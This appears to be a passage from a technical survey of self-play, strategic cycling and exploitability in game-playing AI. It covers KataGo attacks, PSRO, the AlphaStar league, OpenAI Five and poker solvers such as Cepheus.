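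These rules have no regret in the long run, so in two-player zero-sum games the average strategies approach an equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues study the current strategies in continuous time, as if every step were infinitely small. They prove that if some equilibrium uses every choice with positive probability, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

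Matching pennies shows why. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of heads. If both use the hedging rule in continuous time, the quantity

x(1 − x) · y(1 − y)

never changes. At the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half, it is 0.0625. If the players start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, it is 0.04 and stays there, so they can never reach the equilibrium. The second player shifts towards tails to exploit the first player's preference for heads. The first player then shifts towards tails as well, and so on around the loop. Each player keeps returning to an 80% preference for one side, which a best response could exploit for 0.6 points a round.

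The general proof uses a similar constant, which *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) interprets as a kind of energy that corresponds to the players' total distance from the equilibrium. The constant keeps the differences between the running totals from growing without limit. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that a cloud of starting points, measured in terms of these differences, keeps its volume as the players learn, so it cannot shrink to a point. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that almost every path returns close to its start in a system that, like this one, preserves volume and stays within bounds.

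If no equilibrium uses every choice, the players gradually stop making the unused choices and shift among the rest. They are sure to settle on a single pair of strategies only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and it involves no randomising.

In Go, one colour can force a win, and every equilibrium strategy for that colour beats every opponent. An idealised learner playing that colour would end up choosing among these strategies, and switching between them would do no harm. But this learner needs a separate running total for every complete strategy, and Go has far too many strategies for that. If a real program goes in circles in a game with perfect information, its shortcuts must be the cause, such as training only on positions that its current opponent reaches.

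*JiangJun* (2023), a study of xiangqi (Chinese chess), found that three AlphaZero-style programs from successive stages of the same self-play run beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### The spinning top hypothesis

How much cycling matters for a very strong program depends on the skill level at which it occurs. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the strategies in games people enjoy playing form a shape like a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. The few strategies at the bottom lose to nearly everything, typically because they try to lose. The middle contains many styles that counter one another. Towards the top, games depend more on skill and less on style, so the cycles shrink as players approach a Nash equilibrium.

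Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be very wide. Go, for instance, contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player has an identification number and fills one half of the board in an order that encodes it. The 180 points in each half can be filled in more than 2^1000 orders, each encoding a different number. Once both players have read each other's number, they look up the winner in a shared table, and the other player resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one giant cycle. Nobody would play like this, and the proof doesn't show that cycles become rarer near the top.

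In their experiments, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players per game from simple search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They computed an equilibrium over all the players, put the players that appeared in it into a first cluster, removed them, and repeated this with the rest. A cluster's place in this order measures skill, and its size measures how much cycling there is at that level. In all the real games they tried, the clusters were largest in the middle. In Blotto, a game from the theory literature in which players divide their forces among several fields, the clusters kept growing towards the top.

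The evidence on Go comes from 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For StarCraft II, Czarnecki and colleagues used 900 players from the training run of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game. They caution that results from these players apply to AlphaStar rather than to StarCraft. Every later player had trained to beat the earliest ones, which never had a chance to adapt, so the earliest look as if they were trying to lose.

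Later work found the same shape in games between humans. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analysed a billion chess games and found the most cycling at the ratings with the most players. *JiangJun* found that rock-paper-scissors cycles in xiangqi were most common among players who win 40% to 60% of the time.

However, part of the xiangqi result follows from arithmetic alone. A three-player cycle that includes a player needs one opponent who beats that player and one who loses to them. With 100 opponents, a player who beats 50 of them can belong to at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 such cycles, while a player who beats 95 can belong to at most 95 × 5 = 475. Counting cycles by win rate will therefore tend to produce a narrow top in any game. Measuring cluster sizes avoids this problem, as Blotto shows.

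### Do the Go attacks refute it?

Wang and colleagues took the hypothesis to imply that match results involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Instead, they found a cycle among players of very different strengths. Their attacker beat KataGo at superhuman settings, KataGo is far stronger than any amateur, and amateurs beat the attacker. They put the attacker on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games in a month and received a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly a novice's level.

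The attack rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues describe first. In this version, a game has strict layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. All members of a cycle must therefore share a layer. KataGo would then be in the same layer as a novice, and the top would not be narrow at KataGo's level.

But they present strict layers as a simplification. For the clusters in their experiments, they prove only that a higher cluster does at least as well as a lower one when each is represented by its best mixture of players. A particular player in the higher cluster can still lose to a much weaker one. The hypothesis is also about how common cycles are, and opponents that beat KataGo may be extremely rare among all possible Go players. Nobody seems to have met one by chance before Wang and colleagues trained theirs.

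A defender of the spinning-top picture can also argue that KataGo is nowhere near the top, which is perfect play. A large lead over humans doesn't show that a program is close to perfect. An unexploitable player can't be part of a cycle, because no opponent beats it on average. On this view, the attack is evidence about how high KataGo sits on the spinning top and doesn't contradict the shape.

Even if this defence works, the hypothesis doesn't show that a very strong program is hard to exploit, because no rating guarantees that the program has reached the narrow part, and one rare opponent is enough to exploit it. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warned that cycles could affect training algorithms far more than humans, because an algorithm given the goal of beating certain players may find a very weak strategy that beats them.

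### Forgotten lessons and lessons never learned

A program can lose to a weak opponent for two different reasons. In *cycling*, the program learned the right reply but lost it while adapting to newer opponents. With a *blind spot*, it never learned the reply because training never required it. Both leave the program exploitable, so exploitability alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

The previous section described cycling in a game where the first player goes left or right and the second player keeps forgetting one of the two replies. The first player might also have a third option, going straight ahead, which wins unless the second player knows the reply. If the first player never tries it, the second player never learns the reply and has a blind spot. This can easily happen in self-play, where both sides are copies of the same program. If the program wrongly considers a plan hopeless,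 it rarely tries the plan and rarely has to defend against it.

One way to tell the two apart is to test older versions. If an early version handles an attack correctly and a later one doesn't, the program has probably forgotten something. KataGo seems at first to fit this pattern. When Wang and colleagues' attacker was partway through training, it consistently beat two later KataGo networks playing without search, while its win rate against a much earlier one was falling.

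A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied sampled games and came to a different explanation. The early network didn't seem to recognise the trap. It played many defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones. It still lost a fair number of games. If this is right, the later networks had dropped a cautious habit but had not lost an ability to recognise the trap. The team therefore describes the weaknesses as blind spots.

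KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, and the new networks defended well against the original attacker. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new attacker that used the same general kind of trap and won 56% of its games against a May 2024 network using 65,536 search visits per move. That network could still defend against the original attack, but it had not learned to defend against this kind of trap in general.

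The two problems also need different remedies. Training a program against its old versions helps prevent forgetting, because it has to keep beating them. This does little for a blind spot that all the old versions share, because none of them will exploit it.

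## Does training against a population escape the cycles?

In theory, training against a population escapes the cycles. A program can keep its earlier opponents and train against a well-chosen mixture of them, and in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies this leads to a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that every round of training finds an exact best response, which no program can do in a large game. In practice, population training makes programs less likely to forget how to beat earlier opponents and often makes them stronger, but newly trained opponents have still beaten them.

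### The double oracle method

The simplest version with a guarantee is the *double oracle* method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response to a given opponent, and each of the two players has one. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a small pool of strategies for each player.
2. Fill in a table with the average result of every strategy in one pool against every strategy in the other.
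3. Solve the table as a small game of its own. This gives an equilibrium mixture over each pool.
4. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, searching the full game and not just the pool.
5. If a best response does better than the current mixture, add it to the pool and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

When the method stops, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. It must stop eventually, because the game has finitely many strategies and each round before then adds a new one to the pool. Any strategy that does better than the mixture must be new, since the mixture is already an equilibrium among the strategies in the pool.

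In rock-paper-scissors, both players can share one pool. Suppose it contains only rock at first.

| Pool | Equilibrium mixture over the pool | Best response | Exploitability of the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

Self-play that starts from rock finds the same three throws in the same order, but then returns to rock and repeats the cycle. The double oracle method keeps all three throws in its pool, and the equilibrium of the full payoff table is to play each with equal probability.

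The method also works in the left-or-right game from earlier sections, where self-play could cycle forever. The first player's pool soon contains both moves. The second player's pool may contain one strategy that replies correctly only on the left and another that replies correctly only on the right. At the equilibrium of this table, the first player goes each way half the time, and the best response is a strategy that replies correctly on both sides. This strategy is unexploitable without any mixing, as we would hope in a game with perfect information.

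If the first player can also go straight ahead, as in the previous section's example of a blind spot, computing an exact best response will reveal that option once nothing else wins, but a learner that never tries it will miss it. Population training therefore stops the cycling, but it fixes a blind spot only if the search for best responses is good enough to find the missing option.

### Policy-space response oracles

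In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) adapted the double oracle method to games too large to search completely, and called the result *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. Each strategy in the pool is a neural network, and the first one plays at random. The program estimates the table by simulating games between the networks. To find a new best response, it trains a network against frozen opponents, drawing one from the current mixture for each game.

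PSRO can use any rule to turn the table into a mixture, and some familiar methods are special cases:

- If all the weight goes to the newest network, each version trains only against its predecessor, as in the idealised self-play of the previous section.
- If all past networks get equal weight, the method is a form of fictitious play.
- If the weights come from the equilibrium of the table, it is the double oracle method.

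Lanctot and colleagues preferred a compromise that gives every network in the pool at least a small share of the games. A network trained against the exact equilibrium mixture may never learn to handle strategies that get no weight in it.

Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO and a faster parallel version in Leduc poker. Both reduced exploitability more quickly than neural fictitious play at first, but then levelled off, and in the two-player game neural fictitious play ended up less exploitable. The researchers attribute this to PSRO picking one network before the game and using it throughout, whereas the averaging network in neural fictitious play learns a separate mixture of moves for each situation, which can be more accurate late in a hand. However, PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents, presumably because its networks had trained to exploit particular mistakes.

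In another experiment, Lanctot and colleagues showed how strongly programs can adapt to the partner they train with. Pairs of programs learned laser tag, a game in which each player scores points for tagging the other. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and then paired players from different runs. On the smallest of three maps, the pair's combined score fell from 30.4 to 20.0, and on the largest it fell from 20.2 to 5.7. With the parallel version of PSRO, the scores fell much less, from 28.2 to 26.6 on the smallest map and from 18.7 to 15.9 on the largest.

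These figures are for the whole mixture. Lanctot and colleagues also tested the last network alone and concluded that the mixture is important. Their results support this on two maps, but on the largest map the last network lost 12% of its score with an unfamiliar partner, while the mixture lost 15%.

### Many rounds, and sometimes backwards

The double oracle guarantee doesn't put a practical limit on the number of rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the pool must contain every strategy because the only equilibrium uses all of them. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria in many games need fewer strategies as the games get longer, but double oracle can be slow even when the equilibrium is a single strategy.

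One example is a game with 100 numbered strategies, in which a higher number beats a lower one by 1 point, or by 2 if the numbers are adjacent. Strategy 100 beats everything else, so it is unexploitable. If the pool starts with strategy 1, the best response is strategy 2, since it wins by 2 points and all the others win by only 1. The best response to strategy 2 is strategy 3, and so on. The method needs 99 rounds to reach strategy 100, and the exploitability stays at 2 until the last round.

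*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no mixing rule based only on results within the pool avoids this problem in every game. For any such rule, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either fails to reach an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. This holds even with exact best responses, so better training wouldn't help. In some of these games, a different mixture would lead to an equilibrium in a few rounds, but finding it requires knowing results from outside the pool.

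Exploitability can also rise as the pool grows. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, scissors wins 3 points against paper, while the other wins are worth 1. If the pool starts with only rock, its exploitability is 1. After paper joins, the equilibrium over the pool is to always play paper, which loses 3 points a round to scissors, so exploitability rises to 3. It drops to 0 only when scissors joins.

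The pool of rock and paper contains a safer mixture. A player who throws rock 60% of the time and paper 40% loses at most 0.6 points a round on average:

- Against scissors: 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- Against paper: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Zhang and colleagues define *population exploitability* as the lowest exploitability that any mixture over the pool can achieve. It cannot rise as the pool grows, because the old mixtures remain available. A 2022 variant, Anytime PSRO, searches for this least exploitable mixture and trains the next network against it. But the mixture is hard to find, since it depends on opponents that are not in the pool yet.

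Zhang and colleagues' program trains candidate networks against several mixtures, estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each candidate, and adds the best one along with a best response to the improved pool. They compared it with other versions of PSRO in Goofspiel, a card game in which both players bid for prizes at the same time. After about 154 million training steps with 13 cards, their method had an estimated population exploitability of 0.05. Standard PSRO, which uses the equilibrium of the table, was at 0.19, down from 0.58 at 19 million steps.

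These estimates rely on trained opponents and are noisy. For example, the estimate for PSRO with equal weights rose from 0.20 to 0.25 late in training, when the true value could not have risen. The difference between 0.05 and 0.19 is probably too large to be noise, but the experiment had no plain self-play program for comparison. It therefore shows that the choice of opponents matters within population training, but not how much population training improves on plain self-play.

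### Training on strengths instead of weaknesses

Balduzzi and colleagues had a different objection, that the double oracle method can stop too early for their purposes. In the disc game, an equal mixture of three points spaced evenly around the centre plays like the centre. Nothing beats it, so the method adds nothing more and stops. But if the three points are close to the centre, they beat one another only narrowly, and a player limited to them can't take much advantage of a weak opponent.

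Their alternative is *rectified Nash response*. It computes the equilibrium of the table as before. For each player with positive weight in that equilibrium, it then trains a new player against only the members that the old player beats or ties, in proportion to their equilibrium weights. Rock, for example, practises against scissors and gets better at beating scissors. In the disc game this pushes the players outwards, so the population covers more of the disc.

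Balduzzi and colleagues also considered the more obvious approach of training players against opponents that beat them. Rock would become more like scissors, paper more like rock, and the population would shrink towards the centre. They count this as a failure because diversity disappears. But the centre is the one unexploitable point on the disc, so this outcome would suit a developer who wanted a single safe player. Rectified Nash response is better for developers who want a varied population that can exploit many opponents.

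They tested it in Blotto, where each player divides 10 coins over three areas. To compare two populations, they recorded the average result when each played its best mixture against the other. Rectified Nash response did better than the double oracle version, fictitious play and self-play across a wide range of training budgets, and self-play did worst.

However, this comparison used only the final player from self-play. When Balduzzi and colleagues instead used a mixture chosen from all the players in the self-play run, self-play slightly outperformed the double oracle version and fictitious play in Blotto. In a second game, differentiable Lotto, it still did worst, but by a smaller margin. So at least in Blotto, much of self-play's disadvantage came from discarding earlier players rather than from how it found new ones.

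The comparison doesn't measure exploitability. It would if the opposing population contained every strategy in the game, but that population contained only the strategies another learning method had found.

### The AlphaStar league

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) built a population for a much larger game. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units and need different strategies.

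AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind then ran a *league* with 12 learning programs: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, divided equally among the races. Each program regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days.

| Program | Opponents in training | Return to the imitation network |
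| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent | Current main agents (35%); all past players (50%); past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or at times their earlier versions if it wins less than 20% of games | After each frozen copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | After a quarter of frozen copies |

A main exploiter adds a copy of itself to the league when it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when it runs out of time. It doesn't need to play well against other agents. Its training is a rough version of the best-response step that KataGo's training loop lacks. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat.

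Fictitious play would give all past players equal weight, which wastes games on opponents that the program already beats. The league instead picks opponent B for program A with a probability proportional to

(1 − P(A beats B))^p

where p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose a program beats three opponents 99%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, it plays the hardest one in about 76% of its games, the middle one in 24%, and the easiest one almost never. Vinyals and colleagues explain that this is closer to maximising the worst result than the average one. A rare but effective exploit would hardly affect the average over a large league, so a program trained on the average might ignore it.

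Programs that are struggling instead weight each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the chance of winning. In the same example, they would play the middle opponent 71% of the time, and so mostly face opponents at their own level.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in smaller experiments with one map and one race. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. This rose to 1,693 with main exploiters and to 1,824 with league exploiters as well. They also scored whole leagues on a measure like the one Balduzzi and colleagues used in Blotto, which gave 6% for main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters, and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Part of that gain may come from including the exploiters in the league's mixture, but the main agents improved too, since the Elo ratings are theirs.

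They also compared ways of choosing opponents when the league had only main agents. Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, nearly as high as the mixture of self-play and games against difficult past opponents. But its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that kept playing old opponents. This is direct evidence that training against a population reduces forgetting, and that agents with similar Elo ratings can differ in how much they forget.

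The final agents played 30 games each, anonymously, on the game's official server and were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players with every race. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Opponents who didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, and might never meet it again, had little chance to look for a weakness.

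They also report that main exploiters became less successful during training, while the main agents improved against a separate set of programs that followed particular human strategies. The equilibrium over all players in the league put most of its weight on recent ones, which suggests that training was not cycling through the same strategies.

But an exploiter may become less successful because the main agent has improved or because the exploiter can't find the remaining weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) offers some support for the second explanation. It introduces exploiters that pursue specified goals and reports that they are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

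AlphaStar's exploiters also relied on human games to find strategies. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a program that has learned to fight with ground units is very unlikely to discover air units by trial and error, because building and using them takes many correct actions in a row, and doing it badly loses games. An exploiter that starts from random play could miss a winning strategy for the same reason. In the small experiments, the program reached an Elo of only 149 without human data.

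### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a simpler mixture of opponents for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the program, OpenAI Five, which played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. It had no exploiters, but training randomly varied the characters and their equipment so that the program would meet more kinds of situations.

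On 13 April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in a version of the game with 17 of the 117 playable characters. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. The company knew that players could exploit its earlier program for one-on-one games with clever strategies, and wanted to find out whether they could exploit the new one too.

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against members of the public. It lost 42 games to 29 teams. Berner and colleagues included 3,140 abandoned games in its 7,215 wins, but even without those, it won 99% of its games.

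One team was responsible for ten of the 42 losses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that this team won ten games in a row by split-pushing each time, which means attacking several parts of the map at once instead of meeting the opposing team in one large fight.

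If each game had an independent 1% chance of an upset, ten in a row would be almost impossible. Much more likely, the team had found a weakness it could use repeatedly. The 99.4% figure is almost no guide to that weakness, because most of the other teams didn't know about it or couldn't exploit it. They also had only four days to copy the team's plan. The program was no longer learning, so it couldn't adapt.

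### Do populations make programs harder to exploit?

The most direct test is to train a new opponent against the finished program. Czempin and Gleave (2022) did this in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, using programs they had trained against populations of different sizes in two simple simulated games. Attackers needed more training to beat a program that had learned from a population, and larger populations gave more protection, but population training did not rule out attacks.

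Ding ran a similar test in the fighting game Street Fighter II, with less encouraging results. He compared five ways of training two players. In independent learning, the closest of the five to plain self-play, two programs learn by playing each other. The two-timescale version makes one of them learn more slowly. The other three methods were fictitious play, PSRO and a small version of the AlphaStar league.

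Ding chose the player with the highest Elo from each method, froze it and trained an opponent against it with PPO until the opponent stopped improving. He did this separately for the left and right sides of the screen.

| Training method | Best Elo (left / right) | Trained opponent's win rate (left / right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent learning | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
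| Fictitious play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league and PSRO were clearly stronger by Elo, but their players were about as easy to exploit as those from independent learning, with differences mostly within the margins of error. The league had also trained for around 14 times as many steps. People could also beat the programs fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

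Ding concludes that methods such as the league and PSRO can make a program more robust. He bases this on a comparison with a program that trained only against the game's built-in opponents and lost 99% of its games to a trained opponent. The table gives little reason to think that training against a population helped more than independent learning did.

This result is limited in two ways. The built-in opponents beat most of the trained players, so none of these programs was close to mastering the game, and training against a population might matter more at a higher level. The test also used a single frozen player from each population, whereas the guarantees for fictitious play and PSRO apply to a mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, every member of the final pool has an exploitability of 1 even though the mixture is unexploitable. But AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also played their public matches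 as single trained networks for a given race or team, so testing one player fairly reflects how developers use these methods.

Rudolph and colleagues partly avoided both problems in the comparison described earlier by measuring exploitability exactly. PSRO was one of the specialised methods that did no better than PPO. Training against a population is therefore not always the most efficient way to lower exploitability, at least in games where an ordinary method can learn to randomise well enough.

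Some researchers search for situations where a program plays badly, instead of searching for strong opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) tests TiZero, a program that plays simulated football, from many starting positions. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas and groups positions by which area the ball is in. It keeps the positions where TiZero does worst compared with a reference program, and makes small changes to them to find even worse ones. This can reveal mistakes that a trained opponent would take a long time to reach. It doesn't by itself show that the program is exploitable, because an opponent must also be able to bring about those positions in a real game.

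### Population training and Go

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a full-size Go program with PSRO or an AlphaStar-style league. The nearest case is probably the study that found cycles in xiangqi. *JiangJun* combined AlphaZero-style search with PSRO. For Go, researchers have trained attackers against KataGo and then trained KataGo against the attackers (described in a later section). The attackers resemble the league's main exploiters, but this training began only after KataGo was superhuman.

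One obstacle is the amount of compute required. Every new member of the pool needs its own training run, and PSRO also needs enough games between every pair of members to fill in the table. A pool of 900 players, as in the AlphaStar league, has more than 400,000 pairs.

Unlike StarCraft and poker, Go is a game of perfect information, so a population method could in principle end with one unexploitable network, as in the left-or-right game, and developers wouldn't have to keep a mixture. For that to happen, the training opponents would have to discover every kind of position that the network misjudges. If they all started as copies of KataGo, they might misjudge the same positions.

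## Has any self-play program come close to unexploitable play?

Yes, the program Cepheus has done so in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker that people play for money. It plays so close to a Nash equilibrium that a lifetime of games could not reliably reveal the difference. Some learning programs have also found exact equilibria on a tiny board. Several leading no-limit poker programs were designed to play an equilibrium but missed it by a wide margin.

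### Tournament results and the worst case

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of every bet. Before each hand, one player must bet an amount called the *big blind*, and the other must bet half that. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind, or *milliblinds*, per hand. If the big blind is $10, a milliblind is one cent.

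A player who folds every hand loses $10 in one seat and $5 in the other, an average of 750 milliblinds a hand. By professionals' rule of thumb, a strong player should aim to win at least 50 milliblinds a hand.

The two-player limit game has about 9 × 10^17 states, so a computer that checked three billion a second would need about ten years to find one best response. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to 76 processor-days while still computing an exact result. Their method goes through only the events that both players can see and tracks how likely the program is to hold each possible pair of cards. It also treats hands that differ only in their suits as the same when the suits don't matter.

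They applied the method to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. All figures are in milliblinds per hand.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Hyperborean narrowly lost to Rockhopper but was less than half as exploitable. PULPO did about as well against Rockhopper as GGValuta, but a best response would win far more from PULPO than from GGValuta. Even Hyperborean could lose more than 2.5 times what a professional hopes to win, although Johanson and colleagues think an opponent would be unlikely to win that much without knowing its complete strategy in advance.

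Most of these programs were trained toward an equilibrium, but of a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues tracked two strategies during this kind of training. Both strategies quickly became less exploitable in the real game, then slowly became more exploitable, even as they kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game.

### Cepheus

Bowling, Burch and colleagues avoided this problem by solving the full game, a result they first published in 2015 and describe in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). They used CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization, which they describe as repeated self-play between two regret-minimizing algorithms. The computation covered all of the game's roughly 3 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.4 × 10^13 after removing symmetries. It ran for 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers and used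 900 processor-years.

The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds per hand. With a $10 big blind, a perfect opponent would win about one cent a hand from it.

Bowling and colleagues had set themselves a target of 1 milliblind. They imagined someone playing a best response for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck could still hide a small average profit:

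1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds

The factor 1.64 corresponds to 95% confidence, so a player whose true advantage is 1 milliblind a hand still has about a 1 in 20 chance of being behind after all those years. This is why Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved.

The usual guarantee for regret minimization covers the average of all past strategies, but Cepheus uses the latest one. With CFR+, the latest strategy regularly approached an equilibrium in practice. The team also computed an average, found that it was more exploitable, and discarded it.

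A program's results against Cepheus are a poor guide to its worst-case performance. The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost 19 milliblinds a hand to Cepheus, slightly less than the 22 that the 2008 version lost, even though its exploitability had risen from 267 to 441. The 2009 version used a finer-grained model of the game but solved it in separate pieces, which improved its ordinary play but removed any guarantee about the worst case.

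Cepheus shows that self-play can get extremely close to an equilibrium in a game with hidden information. But each round of its training visits every decision in the game and stores a separate entry for each one, and a game the size of Go has too many decisions for such a table.

### Large losses in no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The competition version has more than 10^160 decision points, so no one can compute an exact best response. The leading programs of 2016 solved a simplified game that grouped hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated the solution back to the real game.

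Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four such programs with a simple attacker. The attacker can look up how the program would play each of its 1,326 possible hands. After every move it updates the probability that the program holds each one. It then estimates the value of a raise of size a as

F · P + (1 − F) · [W · (P + a) − (1 − W) · (c + a)]

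P is the pot, F is the chance that the program folds, W is the attacker's chance of winning if the program stays in, and c is the number of chips needed to match the current bet. The first part of the formula is the profit from making the program fold. The second part is the expected result if the program matches the raise and nobody bets again. The attacker compares the formula's value with the value of calling or folding and picks the best option. It does not plan its own later bets.

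Even so, it won more than 3,180 milliblinds a hand from each program, with 97.5% confidence. With a $10 big blind, that is over $31 a hand. The programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Yet the competition's three best programs had finished within 24 milliblinds of one another in their one-on-one matches.

Most of the losses came from grouping hands. The attacker won thousands of milliblinds from the two Hyperborean versions even when it used only bet sizes they had trained on. Both versions had nearly solved their simplified games, so more training on those games was unlikely to help much.

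### Why a failed attack proves little

Unlike an exact best response, an attacker of this kind gives only a *lower bound* on a program's exploitability. If it loses, the program may still have weaknesses that the attacker failed to find.

Lisý and Bowling show how much the results depend on the attacker. They varied which bets the attacker could make and in which rounds it looked for the best move (in the other rounds, it only checked or called). Their targets were Slumbot, which had come second in the 2016 competition, and a program that distinguishes every hand but has trained with only two bets, one the size of the pot and the other all remaining chips.

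| Attacker's options | Winnings from Slumbot | Winnings from the program that distinguishes every hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold or call, all rounds | 522 | −424 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything, last two rounds | 4,020 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 763 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 3,763 | 2,403 |

The second program can be exploited, though someone who had tried only the first two attacks might have concluded that it was safe. A full best response limited to fold, call and the same two bets wins 90 milliblinds a hand from it, and the simple attacker wins 2,403 once it can make other bets.

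The attack on Slumbot became much stronger when the attacker waited to bet. When it could use all its bet sizes from the start, it bet too much before it had learned much about Slumbot's cards. Slumbot's strategy was the same in every test, so the difference between 763 and 3,763 comes entirely from the attacker.

The evidence for newer programs in large games comes mostly from matches or from opponents trained to exploit them. Fan and Farina report that their program beat a 2022 version of Slumbot by 33 milliblinds a hand, with an uncertainty of 19, over a million hands. They don't consider this a decisive win, and the result doesn't limit how much a best response could win against their program.

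Yu and colleagues trained an attacker against each of their programs for no-limit hold'em, Battleship and a large version of Liar's Dice. They gave all the attackers the same training budget and acknowledge that the results are lower bounds on exploitability. An equal budget makes the comparison fairer, but a program can still look safer than another because its weaknesses take longer to find.

The same caution applies to Stratego. Rudolph and colleagues list DeepNash among the programs whose developers relied on match results or approximate measures rather than exact exploitability. A newer program, from Samuel Sokota and colleagues in 2025, plays at a superhuman level, but that doesn't establish how it would do against the opponent best able to exploit it.

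### Exact results in small games

In smaller games, researchers can check learning programs against an exact best response. Two examples are Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, in which players cannot see each other's pieces. In Dark Hex, played here on a 3×3 board, each player tries to connect two opposite edges. In both games, a player who tries an occupied cell discovers the hidden piece and must choose another. In the "abrupt" versions, the player loses the turn instead.

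These games have between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations a player can face, compared with 936 in Leduc poker and 12 in Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for the larger games in roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

They first solved the games with methods that go through the whole game and store a separate entry for each situation. With a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, a version of counterfactual regret minimization had an exploitability of about 0.001 in abrupt Dark Hex and 0.0004 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe after 512 rounds. Fictitious play was still more than 100 times as exploitable after the same number of rounds.

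Neural networks that learn from sampled games were much further from unexploitable play. To check their implementation, Rudolph and colleagues trained networks with magnetic mirror descent for 10 million steps and estimated an exploitability of about 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex and 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. An exploitability of 0.20 means that a best response wins 60% of its games if it plays each seat equally often. Preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability would keep falling with more training.

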